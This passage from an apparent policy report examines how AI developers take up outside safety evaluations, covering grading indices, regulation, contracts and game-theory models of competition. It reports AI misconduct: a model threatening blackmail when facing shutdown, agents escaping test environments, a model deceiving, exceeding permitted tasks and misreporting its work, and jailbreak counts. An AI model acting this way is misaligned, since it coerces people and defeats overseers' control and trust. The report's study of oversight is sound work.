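A change that follows a report may have other causes. OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors came after the Hugging Face reports, but also after Altman's promise and the White House Accord. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, citing about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. ITPro reads OpenAI's announcement as an admission that political pressure forced it to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. We can't tell from public statements which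 account is right or how much the outside reports contributed.

Evidence from inside the company would help. An evaluator could separately ask a manager and an engineer who proposed the change, when, and which documents that person was using. If a draft of the change is older than the evaluators' first message, the evaluation didn't start it. But evaluators rarely get this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations haven't included access to a developer's live internal systems, which also makes it difficult to verify changes to internal safeguards.

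Even evaluators who are given access inside a company may not be able to publish what they learn. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction seems a reasonable protection against rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence about its own motives.

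### What repeated grading can show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has graded companies' safety practices since 2024, so it might seem an obvious way to follow uptake. The fourth edition (July 2026) lists each company's grade next to its grade from the previous winter. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
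| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies graded twice got a lower grade the second time, and only Meta got a higher one. The industry may have become less safe, but there are several other possible explanations.

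The criteria changed slightly in the 2026 edition, which keeps 35 indicators from the previous one and adds two, on how companies handle serious incidents and on military use. Both are in the current harms domain, which now has nine indicators. A company could lose marks there for something it was already doing in 2025. Readers can't remove the new indicators and recalculate the scores, because the reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

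One reviewer's judgement can decide a grade when the score is close to a boundary. OpenAI missed a C+ by about 0.02 points. Seven reviewers graded it in six domains, and if reviewers and domains counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one reviewer had graded it one step higher in four domains. A change that small is weak evidence that the company did anything differently. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more capable, so a company that changed nothing could get a lower grade.

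The evidence about a company can change even when its practice doesn't. The Index combines public documents with a survey of the companies, which five of the nine answered in 2026. A company that answers for the first time gives the reviewers more evidence, and answering is itself one of the indicators.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a similar problem with grades from the French non-profit SaferAI, which scored companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025, after a first round in October 2024. Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had earlier scored twice as high as Meta. DeepMind objected that the report left out some of its safety work. Such a score measures what companies have written down, so a company can raise it by describing what it already does.

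Evidence cutoff dates can also make a developer seem to have responded to an evaluation when it hadn't. The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2025) closed its scoring in early July and left out OpenAI's commitment to sign the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI made that commitment before the summer grades came out, but it could first count in the winter edition, where it might look like a reaction to those grades.

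The organisers could make the grades easier to compare across rounds by publishing a second score that uses only the old indicators with fixed weights. They could also mix a few old evidence files, with the dates removed, into each new round. If reviewers give those files lower grades than before, the standard has risen. The reviewers would probably recognise some of the companies, but the check would still be better than none.

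The Index is more useful for tracking specific practices than for tracking overall grades. The summer 2025 edition recommended that Anthropic publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's, and anyone can check later whether it exists. The 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework. A table in the next edition showing how fully each recommendation was adopted would reveal more than the change in a company's grade.

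Tracking specific practices over time also shows when developers backtrack. The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. A count that recorded pledges as uptake when companies made them, without checking again later, would still list all four as successes.

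None of this shows that the Index caused the improvements it records. Sabina Nong, who works on the Index, told Scripps News in *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) that more companies were adopting the best existing practices. This may be true, but the Index has no comparison group of ungraded companies. Its 2026 edition notes that five developers, including Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta, the only company whose grade rose, may therefore have been responding mainly to the law.

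## Why joint findings often change little, and what would make them bind

A joint finding can stall at any point between the first test and the retest. Competition between developers makes this worse, but a developer with no rivals could still leave a fault unfixed. Organisers can prevent some of the causes by planning better, but they can't give themselves the power to demand an answer from developers.

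### Findings that come too late

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

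A joint group needs longer than a single evaluator because its members also have to compare results. The Network's pilot took about two months. A group that started two weeks before a release and worked at the same speed would finish about six weeks after it, when the developer's engineers might already be working on the next version.

By the time a joint finding is published, the developer may have already replaced the model it concerns, as happened with ChatGPT in the broadcasters' study. Evaluators can check whether the finding still holds. The broadcasters could have held back some questions and put them to the new model just before publication. For a fault that affects 45% of answers, 100 new answers give a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to show whether the fault has nearly gone.

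### Findings that name nobody

When several bodies have to approve a sentence, they can often settle a disagreement by making the wording vaguer. The Network's exercise on AI agents didn't name the agents, so no company had to explain a poor result. We don't know whether the members disagreed about naming the agents, since they haven't published their drafts.

A large group can still publish specific findings. The 22 broadcasters named all four assistants, and they probably had less to negotiate once they saw the results because they had agreed on their criteria beforehand.

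Groups can publish stronger joint findings if they draft their main claims before testing, because a member that later wants to soften a claim will have to say why.

### Disputes over the test

In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The story made headlines, but according to Transformer, most of the coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. When UK AISI criticised tests of this kind that July, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed the method was flawed and designed to grab headlines. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most such papers lacked basic scientific rigour.

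The objection was partly fair. The researchers had shown that a model could resort to blackmail under extreme conditions, which is worth knowing, but hadn't measured how often it would in ordinary use. OpenAI advises evaluators to match the test to the claim. To show the most a system can do, they should use the best tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have, and explain why that set-up is realistic. A developer can easily dismiss a sound result if the evaluators draw the wrong conclusion from it.

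When several bodies evaluate a system jointly, a developer can also quote one of them against the others. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work. If the panel couldn't resolve the dispute, the disagreement would stay visible in the assessment record. This seems better than arguing through the press, though a panel from such a small field may share the original evaluators' assumptions.

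### No owner for the reply

A finding may also go unanswered because no one at the developer is responsible for answering it. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a refusal. The broadcasters' findings concerned accuracy, links and relations with publishers, which could easily belong to three different teams, and there is no documented reply from any developer. By contrast, the US institute had a standing agreement with OpenAI when it reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them quickly.

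The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to make decisions. Even when a finding reaches the right engineers, they may then have to wait for someone who is allowed to delay a product.

Independent researchers have often had nowhere to report the flaws they find. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop and notes that software security had reporting systems, legal protections and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, while general-purpose AI did not. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that AI companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service, or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

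Organisers who have contact with a developer should ask it, before testing starts, to name one person who will receive the findings and has the authority to get a product changed. The request takes little effort, and if the developer can't name anyone, the organisers learn early that the findings may not lead to changes.

### No retest

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported retesting the other's models after their exchange in 2025, and UK AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. A retest usually gets less attention than a new finding, and by the time it is due, the evaluators may have run out of money or lost access.

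Developers can make retests easier by giving assessors more than one version of a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidates, so the assessors could in principle check whether a fault in an early version was still there in a later one. Organisers should raise the money for the retest when they raise the money for the first test.

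### Nobody can insist on an answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators. Governments have used little of their own power to support the evaluators, and the Belfer Center found only one case of binding action.

Companies seem more likely to reply to bodies with legal power. In August 2026, the European Commission sent formal questions to the largest AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they had answered (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission was still analysing the answers in November, so we don't know how good they were. The broadcasters had strong evidence and a lot of publicity, but they couldn't fine anyone.

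### The case against voluntary evaluation

Some critics think voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They object mainly that, at present, a developer may release a model unless someone else shows that it is dangerous. Outsiders have to do this with little time and limited access, using tests that can't establish that a model is safe. Any uncertainty therefore favours release. The critics, many of whom fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, want developers to prove that their work is safe enough before they go ahead.

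Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous and outside tests catch six. If developers may release any model the tests don't catch, four dangerous models reach the public. If developers must first prove that a model is safe, perhaps none of those four gets out, but 30 of the 90 safe models might be held up because nobody can prove their safety in time. That delay seems clearly worth it for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a news assistant that leaves out links.

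The critics also say that evaluators lend developers credibility. A company can mention respected evaluators when it launches a model, and few readers will learn that the evaluators had only four days to test it. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show amounts to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

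Another criticism is that even the companies' own evaluation reports rarely affect their decisions. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would show that a model had reached that point. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. If a company would release a model at either score, the test doesn't influence the decision.

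This criticism fits tests of dangerous abilities better than tests of safeguards. When UK AISI breaks through a filter, engineers have something specific to repair, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described repairs that followed such tests. Engineers can't tell from a high score on a biology test what to fix. The score is only a reason to hold the model back, which is much more expensive than a repair.

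### What defenders of evaluation reply

Evaluators say that developers aren't their only audience. UK AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. By that standard, an evaluation can succeed even if the developer does nothing, though a government that learns of a danger still needs a way to act on it.

Evaluations also build methods that binding rules will need, as the history of American drug regulation suggests. Congress moved the burden of proof to drug companies in stages. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, it required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. By then, researchers knew how to run controlled trials, so the law could demand them.

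AI is at an earlier stage. When Illinois begins to require audits in 2028, people who have worked on joint evaluations will be among the few with relevant experience.

The critics answer that money and talent spent on evaluation would do more good in campaigns for stricter laws. This is hard to check. The European Union and Illinois both passed laws while voluntary evaluation was growing, so evaluation didn't prevent those laws, but more campaigning might have produced stronger ones.

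On balance, the replies work well for public institutes, whose job is to advise governments, but less well for an evaluator whose findings mostly appear in a developer's own system card. Such an evaluator could at least insist on a contract requiring the developer to state how long the evaluation lasted and what it left out whenever it cites the evaluation.

### How other industries get an answer

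The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those industries, could make AI companies respond more consistently. In a similar comparison, Brundage and colleagues find that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

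Some of these bodies keep staff inside the businesses they oversee. The US Department of Agriculture has inspectors in slaughterhouses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has them at nuclear power plants. Others can make a company pay for scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for a review by an independent expert.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may be the most useful comparison for a joint evaluation, because it gets answers even though it cannot give orders. After an air crash, its procedure is roughly as follows.

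1. Investigators examine the wreckage and records, and the law gives them the right to do so. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, but the Board writes the analysis and conclusions itself.
2. The Board publishes the probable cause and addresses each safety recommendation to a named recipient.
3. If the recipient is the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the law gives it 90 days to reply. It must say whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses.
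4. The Board judges whether the reply is acceptable and publishes its verdict.
5. If the FAA agrees that an aircraft needs a repair, it can order one, and operators may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.
6. The recommendation stays open until the Board closes it. The Board can record that the response was unacceptable.

The legal deadline applies to the Department, not to airlines or manufacturers. It works because the FAA has authority over both. The table compares this with what happened to the broadcasters' findings.

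| Part of the procedure | NTSB recommendation to the FAA | Broadcasters' findings about AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to examine evidence | Public versions only |
| Duty to respond | Yes | None |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |
| Verification | The Board assesses the action taken | No second international round |
| Follow-up | The recommendation stays open | The EBU repeated its general demands |

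The comparison has limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on clinical trials and civil aviation, points out that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Nobody disputes that a crash happened, whereas many AI findings are estimates of how often something goes wrong. Ninety days is also a long time for a product that its developer may update every few weeks, so 30 days would probably make more sense.

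### What the law requires so far

Europe has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office normally begins by asking for information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to supply, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the information isn't sufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

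Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, independent outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them but doesn't require outsiders to do the work. The code of practice that goes with the Act does call for outside evaluators, with exceptions, but developers can choose whether to sign it. Virkkunen says the Act makes outside evaluation compulsory for very capable models, but NPR reports that the Act only recommends it.

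The Act doesn't oblige a developer to answer an institute or a group of broadcasters. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, as well as a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A joint group can use these to send its finding to an authority the developer must answer.

The Commission went further on 6 November and sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The last question is close to the follow-up that joint evaluators lack. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge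 the EU to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They object that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. There is no documented fine or compulsory evaluation under the new powers so far.

In the United States, the rules mostly concern audits that companies arrange themselves. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to be audited yearly from 2028 by competent, financially independent auditors. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the audit checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework. Neither Transformer nor Kalkar and colleagues mention any duty for companies to respond to other people's findings.

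Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that, under the White House Accord, a committee of each company's board is supposed to review internal and external audits and make the company fix any problems found. This is promising, but the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and covers only audits by the company's own staff and its chosen auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027.

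Several other laws and bills would license or register evaluators, often calling them independent verification organisations. The table is based mainly on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must a developer answer an outside finding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers in force since August 2026 | Not directly, but it must answer the AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | No such duty reported |
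| White House Accord | Voluntary; first dates set in December 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No; they cover the designation and registration of evaluators |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; pilot with up to five evaluators | No; taking part is voluntary |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | No such duty reported; assessments every six months |
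| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Not in the draft, though its sponsors planned a duty to follow the licensed evaluator's advice |

The Great American AI Act would go furthest. Its auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and an aide to one of its sponsors told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do what the auditor considers necessary. In exchange, the bill would ban state laws about the development of AI models for three years, which many safety groups reject. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition before the November elections, and Uuk reports that Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so the bill looks unlikely to pass in this form.

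Joint findings may matter sooner at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices to compel testimony and documents. If a joint evaluation contradicts a company's public claims about its product's safety, the finding might be useful evidence in that investigation.

### Making a finding bind by contract

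Organisers can make findings binding without a law if the developer signs an agreement. Kalkar and colleagues set out a sequence for licensed evaluators that a joint group could copy. For each serious fault, the evaluators describe the problem and the evidence that would show it is fixed. The company then either corrects the fault or gives written reasons for disputing it. The evaluators retest and check that the repair hasn't caused related faults. A group could add the NTSB's rule that a partial acceptance comes with a timetable.

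If the developer won't sign, the group can still note every missed reply in its public record of findings. This puts some pressure on the developer, but very little if it doesn't care about its reputation.

Governments can also use their position as customers to require developers to respond to findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A ministry that buys an AI assistant could refuse to renew the contract while a serious finding remains unanswered.

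### The risks of binding force

Once an evaluator's verdict has legal weight, developers have more reason to influence it. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the industry they examine. They cite research that found evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. Some laws may add to developers' incentive to seek favourable verdicts. Connecticut lets verified companies use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a company that expects lawsuits will prefer a lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues suggest terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

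Companies may also satisfy the checklist without becoming safer. Suppose one company promises to test its model every month against a numerical limit, and another promises to "monitor risks appropriately". Under a law like Illinois's, as Transformer describes it, the second company's audit will be much easier to pass. The Future of Life Institute says that companies' frameworks already sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and such audits could encourage companies to omit them more often. Letting auditors judge whether the precautions are adequate would solve the problem, but the added discretion would make capture more dangerous.

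Developers may also become less open. If every weakness that OpenAI and UK AISI discussed at their weekly meetings in 2025 could have led to a fine, OpenAI would probably have sent its lawyers and shared less. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, so they aren't always hiding the incidents they fail to report.

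European aviation law makes reports of safety incidents compulsory and protects staff who report honest mistakes from punishment. AI rules could similarly spare a developer that reports a fault and repairs it by the deadline, and punish one that hides it. Requiring developers to respond to findings should also discourage openness less than requiring them to obey, since they could refuse and explain why. A determined company could still refuse, so a regulator also needs the power to take products that pose the most serious dangers off the market.

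## How competition among developers affects uptake

A developer deciding whether to fix a fault also has to consider its rivals. A stricter filter takes engineers' time and may refuse some harmless requests, which can drive annoyed customers to a rival that hasn't tightened its own filter. But if the public can compare the two products, the safer one may win business. Competition can therefore slow uptake or speed it up, depending partly on how the joint evaluation is designed.

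### Two developers with the same flaw

Suppose a joint evaluation finds the same flaw in the products of two rival developers. Fixing it costs each developer $4 million. If only one fixes it, that developer also loses $5 million in business to its rival. A developer that leaves the flaw suffers reputational damage worth $5 million. These figures are invented. The table shows the results under three conditions.

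| What the developers do | Basic version | Being the only unfixed company costs 5 more | Leaving the flaw costs 10 in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix | −4 each | −4 each | −4 each |
| Only one fixes | Fixer −9, rival 0 | Fixer −9, rival −5 | Fixer −9, rival −5 |
| Neither fixes | −5 each | −5 each | −10 each |

The basic version is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by leaving the flaw unfixed, whatever its rival does. If the rival fixes, the developer loses 4 by fixing too, but breaks even by doing nothing, because the 5 it gains in business cancels the 5 it loses in reputation. If the rival doesn't fix, the developer loses 9 by fixing and only 5 by doing nothing. So neither fixes and each loses 5, although each would have lost only 4 if both had fixed.

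Now suppose a joint report names both companies, and being the only one with an unfixed flaw costs a further 5. If its rival has fixed the flaw, a developer loses 4 by fixing it too and 5 by not fixing it, so mutual fixing is stable. Mutual inaction is also stable, because fixing alone still costs 9, while doing nothing costs 0 if the rival does nothing too. A developer that is unsure about its rival should fix the flaw only if it thinks the rival is more than 90% likely to do the same. At exactly 90%, fixing costs 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 on average, the same as doing nothing (0.9 × 5 = 4.5).

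If leaving the flaw costs the developer 10 regardless of what its rival does, fixing it is always the better choice. The developer's net loss is 4 instead of 5 if the rival also fixes, and 9 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't. In general, fixing is better whatever the rival does once leaving the flaw costs more than the repair and the lost business combined.

A comparison between companies hurts one that lags behind the others, but if none of them acts, no company looks worse than the rest. In a joint report, the evaluators should therefore also measure every product against a fixed standard and say plainly if all the products fail.

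The example assumes that a fix drives customers away, which isn't always true. Few people would leave Gemini because it had started linking to its sources. If only one developer fixed the flaw and gained 5 from its rival, it would end up 1 ahead and the rival would lose 10, so both would have good reason to fix it quickly. Competition is more likely to block fixes that mainly protect people other than the customer, such as the victims of a scam.

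### Covering every rival and coming back

If evaluators test only one of the two developers, the untested one loses nothing in reputation. The tested one still loses 9 by fixing alone and 5 by doing nothing, so it will probably do nothing. The same problem arises if a group tests four large companies but leaves out a fifth that their customers could easily move to.

Attackers can switch products as well. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and counted the universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because FAR.AI used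 a basic set. A criminal whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so a repair by one company may do very little to protect the public.

The 80% figure suggests that organisers should try to make each developer confident that the others will act. They can send the findings to all the developers on the same day, set one deadline, and publish the names of those that have promised a fix.

The extra penalty for being the only company with an unfixed flaw also depends on somebody checking. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of learning that a company left its flaw in place, the expected penalty is 2.5. A developer whose rival has fixed the flaw then loses 2.5 by leaving its own in place and 4 by fixing it, so it leaves it. With these numbers, fixing is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. If a group has the resources either to test for one more risk or to retest every company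 reliably, but not both, it should usually retest.

### Buyers, insurers and staff

Public rankings have multiplied. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched one that showed large differences in how leading models behave as agents (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Such rankings could make safety a selling point, but there is little evidence so far that buyers switch suppliers because of them.

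Benchmarks have worked well for improving performance. *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the leaders of the benchmarking group MLCommons, reports that results on the group's first speed test for training language models, in 2023, improved nearly threefold within five months. But buyers already wanted faster training and could agree on how to measure it, whereas MLCommons points out that no single measure of safety suits everyone.

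Insurers could have a stronger effect than rankings. If an insurer charged a developer more for a known flaw, the developer would pay more regardless of what its rivals did, as in the last column of the table. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and that they require the AI companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for these risks. Strict purchasing rules would have a similar effect.

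Staff can also put pressure on developers, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 calling for control over the pace of AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). These protests were about the race as a whole, but employees would have a more specific complaint if a joint evaluation showed that only their own company had left a serious flaw unfixed.

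Developers sometimes copy each other even when no one ranks them. In an assessment of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies now use filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has an interest in telling this story, and the other companies may already have been planning similar steps.

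However, most companies are evidently slow to copy their rivals' stricter commitments, at least in their published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI. The median score was 18%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

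Some frameworks explicitly tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues give three examples:

- Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Version 2.0 had no such provision.
- Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta below it.
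- Before 2026, Anthropic's policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little risk.

Each clause makes some sense for a single company, because withholding a dangerous ability protects nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. But when several companies reason this way, each one that lowers its standard also lowers the baseline for the others, and they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen alone. The Frontier Model Forum replies that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Both arguments fit the example, and together they support a fixed standard that applies to every company.

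These clauses apply to how a company judges its own model, not to how it answers outside findings. A developer could still use the same reasoning to dismiss an outside finding by saying that its rivals have the same flaw. A joint report covering all the rivals makes this excuse easier to check, though it may also supply the evidence for it.

### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) said that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Its reasoning, which closely resembles the basic version of the example, was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest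 protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
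2. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own model until it does.
3. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic also lists protections that it plans to keep whatever others do, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

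The example helps show what Anthropic gave up. In the basic version, a developer that promises to fix the flaw regardless of its rival loses 9, because the rival does better by not fixing it. But when there is an extra penalty for being the only unfixed company, the rival does better by fixing the flaw too, since the promise means it won't be acting alone. An unconditional pledge is therefore most valuable when companies that lag behind are penalized. Anthropic judged that the penalty was very small because government action on safety had been slow, which was a plausible view in February 2026.

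Under the second commitment, two companies that each wait for strong evidence about the other may both wait indefinitely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A joint evaluation of every leading company's safeguards could supply some of that information.

People disagree about how much the policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic who pushed for the change, says that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, where the post also appeared, replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter seems right about how most readers understood it. A warning that a promise may change is much weaker than a condition in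 the promise itself.

Competition was one of several reasons for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because this would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also said its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold.

The change wasn't a response to an outside finding, and Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others don't, hasn't arisen yet. The change is good evidence of how a developer thinks about its rivals, but it shows very little about how much a pause would have harmed the developer.

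### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

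The trade-off here was between safety and a feature customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. A fix that makes the model stop and ask for permission more often could also make it less persistent, and a rival might then sell a more persistent agent.

OpenAI held the model back anyway, without any known promise from its rivals to do the same. Several things could explain this apparent exception to the basic version of the example. Customers suffer when an agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so releasing the model might have lost OpenAI business. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents' escapes, so another failure would have done it more damage whatever its rivals did. And it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so the delay probably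 hurt it less than withdrawing its main product would have. The public statements don't show how much each of these mattered.

OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, not after an outside finding. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also mentions UK AISI's finding that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but doesn't say that this finding influenced OpenAI. Unless better evidence appears, the pause should not count as an effect of outside evaluation.

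### How competition distorts uptake

When rankings affect revenue, developers have more reason to tune their products to the published test. Suppose a developer can block only the published test questions, at a cost of 1. If the retest uses the same questions, the developer avoids any loss of reputation, keeps its lenient filter and takes 5 in business from a rival that made a real repair. The developer gains 4 overall, and the rival loses 9. Retesting with unused questions removes most of this advantage.

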